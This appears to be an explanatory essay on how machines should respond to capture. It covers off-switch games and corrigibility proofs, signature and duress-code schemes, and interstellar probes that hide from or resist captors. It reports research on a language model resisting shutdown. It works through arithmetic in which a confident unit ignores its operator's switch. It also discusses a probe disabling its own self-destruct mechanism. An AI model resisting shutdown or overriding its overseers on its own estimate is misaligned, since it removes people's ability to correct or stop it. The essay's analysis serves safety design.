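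The method can also reward a machine for causing its own shutdown. If the machine scores 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, its expected score from watching the toss is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the only tosses without a shutdown are heads, so its expected score rises to 10 even though heads is no more likely. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes giving a machine the goal of being shut down, faces a related objection, that the machine might manipulate people into doing it.

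Soares and colleagues point out that even defining a safe shutdown is hard. A machine putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling its cranes. A drone that shut down in flight would pose the same problem.

Simple machines don't raise these problems because their software, unlike a language model, can't consider ways to disable a switch. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown, and that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulated trials. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that clearer instructions removed the resistance in tests with software alone. Thorstad (2026) warns in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* against drawing broad conclusions from so few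 experiments.

### Corrigible to whom?

Soares and colleagues consider only the case in which programmers press the shutdown button. A unit that cooperated with anyone who tried to alter it would be ideal for a captor. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem for particular circumstances, since a machine may need to respond differently in each. He is concerned with catastrophe rather than theft, but the same definition could require a unit to obey only its operator's requests. The unit would then need a reliable way to identify who made a request.

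*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a machine with five separate scores in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the job. Nayebi proves that this machine will wait for approval however often the human makes the wrong choice. The proof that it benefits people also assumes that the human is "vigilant" and switches the machine off whenever its action would do more harm than stopping. A captor may do the opposite, and the machine would still wait for the captor's approval.

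Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so a machine can do harm while obeying perfectly or do good while failing to respond to its off switch.

Nayebi also shows that no general test can decide, for every machine an attacker has altered, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Suppose a machine misbehaves only if some other program finishes running. A perfect test would have to determine whether that program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. Checking behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible, though. An operator who recovers a unit can also avoid the problem by replacing its software and any suspect hardware instead of trying to prove that the captor's version is safe.

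### An extension with a captor at the switch

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to modelling a captor. The human in its model is sometimes rational and sometimes "anti-rational", which means always picking the worse option. The anti-rational case is meant to represent human error, but it also describes an enemy.

The following extension applies their formula to capture. As before, the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. With probability *q*, the person at the switch is a captor who always chooses the worse outcome for the operator. A good action goes ahead only if the operator has the switch, and a bad one only if the captor does:

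value of waiting = 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × 1 + 0.5 × *q* × (−1) = 0.5 − *q*

Acting without asking and switching off are both still worth zero, so the unit should defer only if *q* is below one half. After one alarm from the earlier example, *q* is 8.7 per cent and waiting is worth 0.41. After two independent alarms, *q* is 90 per cent and waiting is worth −0.40, so the unit should ignore the switch.

The fallible humans in the original game are much less dangerous than a captor. With β = 1, they wrongly refuse an action worth +5 less than 1 per cent of the time, because they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is when a captor tries hardest. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the human in its version of the game has no reason to lie to the robot, but a captor usually does.

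Under this rule, a more confident unit stops deferring at a lower chance of capture. If the unit puts the chance that its action is good at *g* and the chance of capture at *q*, waiting is worth *g* − *q* and acting without asking is worth 2*g* − 1, so waiting is better only if *q* is less than 1 − *g*. A unit that is 95 per cent sure of its plan will therefore stop deferring once the chance of capture passes 5 per cent. One alarm is enough, because 91 per cent of alarms are false and the other 9 per cent are real captures. The unit will then ignore the person at the switch, who is usually the real operator, and nobody can stop it if its plan is wrong.

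This is a strong reason not to let the unit weigh each order for itself. Designers can instead let anyone stop the unit but require the operator's key to approve an action. A captor without the key can then do no worse than stop everything, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which never falls below zero. For a similar reason, anyone can press the emergency stop button on a factory robot, though the button's purpose is to prevent injuries.

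If anyone can stop a unit, a thief can stop one and carry it away. A stopped unit should therefore lock and require a signed order to start again. Stop commands sent by radio still need signatures, but a physical stop button can work for anyone, since a person has to reach each unit to press it.

### Signatures, duress codes and several keyholders

A valid signature doesn't show whether the person using the key is a willing operator, an operator under threat of violence, or a thief.

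An operator under threat can enter a duress code instead of the normal one. It appears to unlock the unit normally but secretly warns headquarters, erases the real keys or opens a false set of maps. Some burglar alarms have a similar code that turns off the siren and silently calls for help.

A duress code can be much better evidence than a motion sensor because few innocent events trigger it. Suppose that someone threatens the operator on one mission in 10,000 and the operator manages to enter the duress code half of the time, while an operator enters it by mistake on one mission in 100,000. Five out of six uses of the code would then indicate a real threat. To keep mistakes rare, the duress code should differ from the normal code in several digits.

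A captor who has heard of duress codes can demand both the normal code and the duress code and compare the results. If the captor has copied the unit's memory, erasing one copy achieves little, because the captor can try the second code on another copy. The false maps also have to convince somebody who may know the area well. The operator must also be willing to risk punishment if the captor discovers the trick.

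Dividing authority among several people makes it harder to steal or extort. Each person holds a separate key, and the unit obeys an order only if enough keyholders sign it. Suppose a captor has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining any one key, each keyholder is unavailable 10 per cent of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a captor can give the order | Chance that the operator's side cannot |
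|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree is better on both counts than relying on one. The operator can also set different requirements for different orders. For example, any one keyholder could stop the unit, while releasing a weapon or loading new software would need two. If all three keyholders travel in the same vehicle, a captor may get every key at once, and the figures in the table no longer apply.

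A unit without a link can't receive signed orders, so its operator has to decide before deployment which actions it may take alone, how long it may keep working without a signed order, and which alarms should make it hold, lock or erase its keys.

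## Interstellar probes seized by another civilisation

The senders of an interstellar probe would have to decide before launch how it should respond to capture, because no order could reach it in time. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 50 years to travel 5 light-years, roughly the distance between neighbouring stars. If another civilisation captured it there, its report would take 5 years to reach home and the reply another 5, so the captor would have the probe for 10 years before an order arrived.

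Permits wouldn't shorten this. The senders would keep renewing them until they learned of the capture after 5 years, and the permits already on their way would keep arriving for 5 more.

Nobody has found a civilisation that might capture a probe, so there are no real cases to study. The arguments come from astronomers, engineers and writers, and a reader can judge them only by their reasoning.

### Bracewell's messenger

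The idea of a probe that talks to whoever finds it comes from *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities* (Bracewell, 1960). Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford University, thought the nearest advanced civilisation was probably more than 100 light-years away, with about 1,000 suitable stars within the same distance of it. Running 1,000 powerful transmitters for many years would be expensive, so he expected such a civilisation to put a probe in orbit around each star instead.

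The probe would run on starlight and listen for radio signals. It would repeat any it picked up, and the inhabitants would hear an echo with an odd delay. If they sent the echo back, the probe would begin its message, using a large store of information and a computer able to hold a conversation. An exchange with a civilisation 100 light-years away takes 200 years by radio, but a nearby probe could answer in seconds.

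Bracewell suggested that the probe's message might open with a television picture of a constellation. The 1960 newspaper report *Astronomer Thinks Message Waiting* described this as the constellation the probe had come from. Such a picture would show strangers where to look for the probe's senders. The probe would also carry its whole library, which a captor might try to take by force.

### Probes that build more probes

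Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a civilisation could send out one probe that would build copies of itself from local materials, and that the copies would travel on and do the same (Centauri Dreams, *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). Freitas estimated in *The Case for Interstellar Probes* (1983) that exploring the whole Galaxy this way would take 1 to 10 million years. If each probe makes ten others, the eleventh generation has 10¹¹ members, about one for every star in the Galaxy.

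*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) draws on the work of the mathematician John von Neumann to explain how a machine can copy itself. The machine carries a complete description of itself. One part copies the description, and another follows it to build a new machine. The new machine receives the copy, which it needs to reproduce in turn.

A self-replicating probe must carry a description of its own design. A captor who can read that description has the plans for every part of the probe, as well as a working factory.

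Tipler used these probes to argue that we are alone. He reasoned that if other civilisations existed, their machines would have reached the Solar System by now, and nobody has seen any. Freitas answered that nobody had searched properly, and that a visiting probe might ignore us.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that wise civilisations would never build self-reproducing probes, because the machines would threaten their builders as well as everyone else. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, described their argument this way in a 2013 article about interstellar probes for the website Centauri Dreams.

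Some arithmetic supports their concern. If 100-tonne probes kept making ten copies each, the 36th generation would weigh as much as all the stars in the Galaxy. They would run out of material long before that, but only an instruction to stop would keep them from consuming the Galaxy they were sent to explore. If that instruction failed in one probe in a billion, a fleet of 10¹¹ would contain about 100 probes that never stopped copying themselves.

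However, the argument explains why we see no probes only if every civilisation makes the same choice, because one exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy with them. A reader of Michaud's essay added that a civilisation could build trillions of long-lived probes that don't reproduce. Another reader, Steve Bowers, pointed out that a colony is a kind of self-reproducing machine too, and its descendants could become just as aggressive.

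The argument works better as advice to anyone thinking of building such a probe. A captor could alter a probe and release it to spread altered copies to other stars, and the senders might not find out until several generations of copies had left.

### A probe that changes its mind

Michaud also advises against letting probes reproduce, because their senders could lose control of them even if nobody captured them. An interstellar probe has to deal with circumstances nobody foresaw, so its instructions can't determine everything it does. He suggests it might also change during the journey, by connecting data in new ways or because radiation altered its programming. New instructions would take years to arrive, and the senders would wait more years to find out whether the probe had followed them.

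Radiation seems the least likely of these causes. A random change to a program is far more likely to break it than to give it a new purpose, and computers can detect and correct many such errors. A probe is much more likely to depart from its senders' wishes because it meets circumstances they did not foresee. The senders would also have trouble telling this from a capture, since in either case they might receive false reports or nothing at all.

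One of Michaud's readers objected that any machine clever enough to build machines can already reproduce. A software rule against reproduction might therefore not be enough, in which case the designer would have to leave out the mining and manufacturing equipment. This would also limit a captor's gain to one probe without a factory.

### How much intelligence it needs

Hein and Baxter divide interstellar probes into four types. An Explorer carries out a science mission that people planned in advance. A Philosopher plans its own research and may build copies of itself. A Founder builds habitats for settlers. An Ambassador handles contact with another civilisation.

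They compare the types with a measure of general intelligence that adds up a machine's expected success over many surroundings and goals:

intelligence = sum of (probability of the surroundings × probability of the goal there × expected success)

The score of an Explorer trained on data from our Solar System falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like that data. A captor's laboratory would be extremely unfamiliar, so the Explorer might not recognise that it had been captured. It could still react to simple triggers, such as someone opening its case, but it couldn't work out what the captor wanted.

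Hein and Baxter imagine an Ambassador probe building a model of the other civilisation and choosing among actions such as observing, sending a message, withdrawing and destroying itself. They estimated in 2018 that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. Bracewell had expected the computer to be the size of a human head. A heavier probe needs more energy to slow down and is easier to notice when it does, which matters if it has to hide.

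Hein and Baxter argue that the encounter is "very likely not cooperative" because the two sides would almost certainly have different goals. But different goals alone don't make cooperation unlikely. Two traders have different goals, yet both can gain from a deal. Cooperation is impossible only if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

They also argue that a weaker AI can't prove that a stronger alien AI is safe, even if it has the alien's entire code. They rely on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A system therefore can't assume in general that whatever it proves is true.

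But a simple program can still prove particular facts about a cleverer one. Suppose a strong chess program sends every move through a short filter that blocks illegal moves. A checking program that plays chess badly can examine the filter and prove that the chess program will never make an illegal move. Hein and Baxter's conclusion that nobody could guarantee a safe encounter is still reasonable in practice, because a captor is unlikely to hand over its code and could hand over a false version.

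### Watson's plan for staying free

Freitas thought that a probe protected its senders much better than a radio beacon, which reveals its position to everyone who receives it. A probe could start a conversation without saying where it came from. It could send encrypted reports through relays in uninhabited star systems, add dummy broadcasts, and lie about its senders' strength to discourage an attack. In an earlier book, *Xenology* (1979), Freitas suggested that two civilisations could each send a probe to a lifeless star, so that neither had to let the other near its home.

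In *A Plan of Operations for a Von Neumann*, Watson (2026) turns such precautions into a detailed procedure for a self-replicating probe that watches a planet before making contact. It is one author's proposal, which he published on his own website in June.

Each of Watson's probes reports only to the probe that built it, never directly to Earth. He reckons that anyone who intercepted a report would learn at most which half of the sky the probe came from. He also forbids the probes to reveal Earth's position before they have reason to trust any inhabitants they find.

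This works better against an eavesdropper than against a captor, because the probe has to know where its parent is to aim a signal at it. At a tenth of the speed of light, a captor could reach the parent in 50 years, look there for the location of the next probe, and follow a chain of ten probes back to Earth in about 500 years. A captor with the probe's keys could also send the parent false reports straight away, and the parent would need ten years to ask a question and receive the answer.

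The probe's knowledge is another weakness. It has to carry some of our languages and history to speak for humanity, and a description of the Sun and its planets could identify the Solar System even if it gave no position.

Watson's probe starts in the outer part of a star system, where it builds its infrastructure. It must not approach the inner planets until it can leave immediately. As the inhabitants get better at detecting it, the probe withdraws in stages.

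| What the inhabitants can detect | What Watson's probe does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because there are none | Works on the planet and in orbit, and builds nearby |
| Only what they can notice without technology | Stays on the surface only where it is isolated from them |
| Activity on their planet | Leaves the surface |
| Activity in orbit or nearby | Leaves orbit and observes from fly-by probes hidden in asteroids |
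| Activity in the inner system | Moves everything else to the outer system and disguises where the asteroids came from |

Watson assumes that detection improves one level at a time. A civilisation that built its instruments in secret could appear to the probe to skip a level, and might watch the probe for years before trying to seize it.

The probe also can't leave when it first arrives. Watson accepts this because a society at Earth's pre-18th-century level is very unlikely to develop spaceflight during the journey. That is reasonable for a short trip. If the senders observe a planet 5 light-years away just before launch, their information is 55 years old when the probe arrives. For a planet 100 light-years away, it would be 1,100 years old, long enough for a society like medieval Europe's to develop radar and rockets. Watson keeps the information recent by using a relay of short trips,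 in which each probe observes its neighbours before launching the next.

One of Watson's precautions seems likely to backfire. If the inhabitants have industry but no spacecraft beyond their own planet, the probe sends several asteroids close to the planet to see how they respond. Watson also says the probe must not look like an imminent threat, but astronomers who saw several asteroids approaching might well think they were under attack.

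Watson tells the probe to defend itself from control because a captor might use it against humanity, but he doesn't say what weapons or other means it may use. He also admits that it can't hide from a sufficiently advanced civilisation.

### Weaker captors and stronger ones

A civilisation without electronics probably couldn't read the probe's memory, so the main danger would be to the captor. A 100-tonne probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much energy as about 10,000 megatons of TNT. It loses that energy when it slows down, but needs at least as much to leave at the same speed. If it carries its own fuel, Watson's requirement that it always be ready to leave means storing all that energy near people who may try to open it. Using an external laser to push the probe would keep the energy source away from them, but someone could seize the laser and use it as a weapon.

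Self-destruction is therefore a poor choice against a weaker captor, unless the probe can break a few components without releasing its fuel. Erasing the probe's memory is much safer, and worth doing even if the captors cannot read it yet, because their descendants might learn how.

Open contact could also change a weaker civilisation, even if the probe withholds technology. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The Fountains of Paradise*, an alien probe called Starglider refuses to describe a more advanced culture's technology to a less advanced one, according to Centauri Dreams' *Talking to Starglider* (2023). But Hein and Baxter note that the same probe refutes the arguments of Thomas Aquinas and ends much of human religion. Bracewell worried that contact would set rival groups against each other. He suggested that a probe should speak through one competent worldwide body, and thought NASA might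 serve.

Stealth is the best option if the would-be captor really is weaker, since it leaves the inhabitants undisturbed and keeps the probe from being captured. If they did capture it, they would learn from even an empty case that somebody else exists. Michaud points out that they might assume the probe was the first of many and conclude that colonists were coming.

Hiding from a much stronger civilisation may do more harm than good. If the inhabitants have watched the probe since it arrived, they learn nothing from its disguise except that it tried to deceive them. Open contact then adds little risk, provided the probe carries nothing its senders need to keep secret.

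Erasure protects information only if no trace of it remains. Write-only logs rely on mathematical problems that nobody on Earth knows how to solve, but a civilisation thousands of years ahead of ours may have solved them. Keys derived from the probe's surroundings would be even weaker, because the captor lives there.

The one-time pad is a kind of encryption that no amount of computing can break, as the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s. Before launch, the senders fill part of the probe's memory with random bits and keep a copy. The probe records a 1 by flipping the next random bit and a 0 by leaving it unchanged. The result still looks random, and only someone with the senders' copy can recover the observation. The method takes no extra space, because each encrypted bit replaces a random one. But the memory chip must keep no trace of each bit's old value, and the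 method can't protect anything that the probe has to read again.

A stronger captor might prevent the probe from destroying itself, or learn a good deal from the debris. It would also be hard to decide when the probe should self-destruct. If revealing Earth's position were a million times worse than losing the probe, the probe should destroy itself as soon as the chance of capture reached one in a million, and a blow from a small meteorite might be enough to set it off. Erasing the probe's record of Earth's position first would remove most of the reason for destroying the rest.

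A probe can't easily tell which kind of captor it has, since a stronger civilisation can pretend to be a weaker one. In *Project Icarus*, Baxter (2013) considered what a planned probe to a nearby star should do if it came across another civilisation. He thought an encounter unlikely but potentially very important, and advised adapting the probe's existing instruments and radio instead of adding special equipment. He also wanted a publicly agreed policy before launch, because none existed. Such a policy could settle how much risk the probe may take with the safety of Earth and of the other civilisation, even if the probe can't identify its captor.

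### Ordering a probe to destroy itself

Watson describes each probe as having value in itself and "its own interests". He forbids its senders to endanger it, and his plan includes no self-destruct command. If he is right about its interests, whether to fit it with an explosive charge is a moral question as well as an engineering one.

People dispute whether a machine can have interests, and intelligence alone may not be enough. But if the probe does have interests, ordering it to destroy itself is like ordering a soldier to die. Armies send soldiers into danger to protect others, but they rarely order one to accept certain death. A soldier may also have volunteered, whereas the senders designed the probe's wishes. They could make the probe willing to die, but its agreement would only reflect their design.

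The builders could at least ask the finished probe before launch, while it could still refuse and stay at home. A probe that never agreed would also be less reliable, because it would have a reason to disable the mechanism as soon as nobody could stop it.

A probe might reduce the loss by sending a copy of itself to its parent before destroying its body. Hein and Baxter suggest that an AI could travel between stars as a radio signal. But Freitas quotes a critic's estimate that a probe up to 80 light-years away could send one bit per second, and at that rate a gigabyte would take about 250 years. At 5 light-years, the same equipment could send 256 times as fast and finish in about a year, but a large AI might need many gigabytes. Some philosophers would also say that the copy is a new individual and that the original still dies.

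Erasing only the memories that endanger other people would harm the probe much less than destroying it. Where the senders don't expect to meet anyone, they can avoid much of the problem by sending an Explorer, which is less likely to have interests.

### When humans are the captors

Humans could be the captors if they found an alien probe in the Solar System. Smith's *On the First Probe to Transit Between Two Interstellar Civilizations* (2023) examines what kind of probe would reach us first. If a civilisation's probes keep getting faster, later ones overtake earlier ones, so the first to arrive may be fairly advanced.

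Suppose that the speed of new probes rises by 1 per cent of the speed of light every century. A probe launched *t* years after the programme begins travels at *t*/10,000 of the speed of light, so it covers *d* light-years and arrives in year

*t* + 10,000 × *d*/*t*

The first probe to arrive is the one launched in year *t* = 100 × √*d*, where *d* is the distance in light-years. That is year 200 for a star 4 light-years away and year 1,000 for one 100 light-years away, from which the probe arrives in year 2,000. The farther away the senders are, the more advanced the first probe to reach us will be. According to Centauri Dreams, Smith concludes that we might find such a machine hard to reverse-engineer.

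Keith Cooper, who edits the magazine *Astronomy Now*, expects governments and companies to try to seize a probe anyway. He imagines them racing to reach one on an asteroid near the Earth, and perhaps fighting over it. A robotic mining craft might also grind up the probe along with the asteroid before anyone knew the probe was there.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 doesn't mention alien probes. Frans von der Dunk, a professor of space law, told Cooper that the best interpretation would treat one like an asteroid, whose resources a licensed company may take. He doubted that rivals would accept this if someone else was about to reach the probe first.

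The comparison with an asteroid is flawed because nobody made the asteroid. The Chinese navy took an American ocean glider in 2016, but finding it at sea didn't make China its owner. The aliens who sent the probe haven't signed any treaty and couldn't bring a case, but they may still regard it as their property. Calling the probe a resource would be worse if it is sentient, which Cooper thinks is possible, though he notes that the law doesn't give dolphins the same rights as people.

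Finders would also be in danger. Cooper points out that the probe might defend itself or its senders might retaliate, and nobody could predict how far either would go. He considers leaving the probe alone but thinks anyone who sends one to our neighbourhood should expect curiosity.

Existing rules for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence don't cover the discovery of a nearby probe. Allen Tough notes in *Small Smart Interstellar Probes* that they deal with signals from many light-years away. He proposed that humans should treat a nearby probe with respect, tell it the truth and deal with it fairly. Watson (2026), in *On Protocols for Activities Following Discovery of an ETI Probe*, calls this "well-intentioned, but wrongheaded", because a mistake could end humanity. Watson would allow humans to lie to the probe until it had proved its good faith.

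Watson advises anyone who finds a probe to assume that it is intelligent, even if it seems not to be, and that it understands our languages and has listened to our communications for years. He also wants finders to keep the discovery secret, because almost anyone with a transmitter could send a message to a nearby probe. He doesn't trust the United Nations to control this or expect powerful states to hand the matter over.

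Secrecy might prevent reckless messages, but it wouldn't hide anything from a probe that was listening. If the news leaked, other states would have reason to fear that the finder had already gained an advantage, which would make Cooper's race more likely. Lying is also risky if the probe can compare what people tell it with what they tell each other. Watson acknowledges that honesty may be the best strategy for both sides.

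His two proposals would work badly together. A probe following his plan would hide, watch and resist control, and finders following his protocol would treat that behaviour as a reason to deceive it. Each side could then have good grounds to suspect the other, even if both were peaceful.

Copying the probe's software would create another danger. In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin warns that a radio message might contain a hostile AI program and offer medical knowledge or military power to persuade someone to run it. He advises against running any alien program, but thinks rivalry between states would tempt someone to try. The same advice applies to files from a captured probe. But a probe has its own computer, so leaving its files alone would not make it harmless.

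Cooper's most practical recommendation is for space agencies and mining companies to learn that such a find is possible, however unlikely, and to survey each asteroid thoroughly before digging. He also wants governments to agree in advance on how to make contact and share what they learn.
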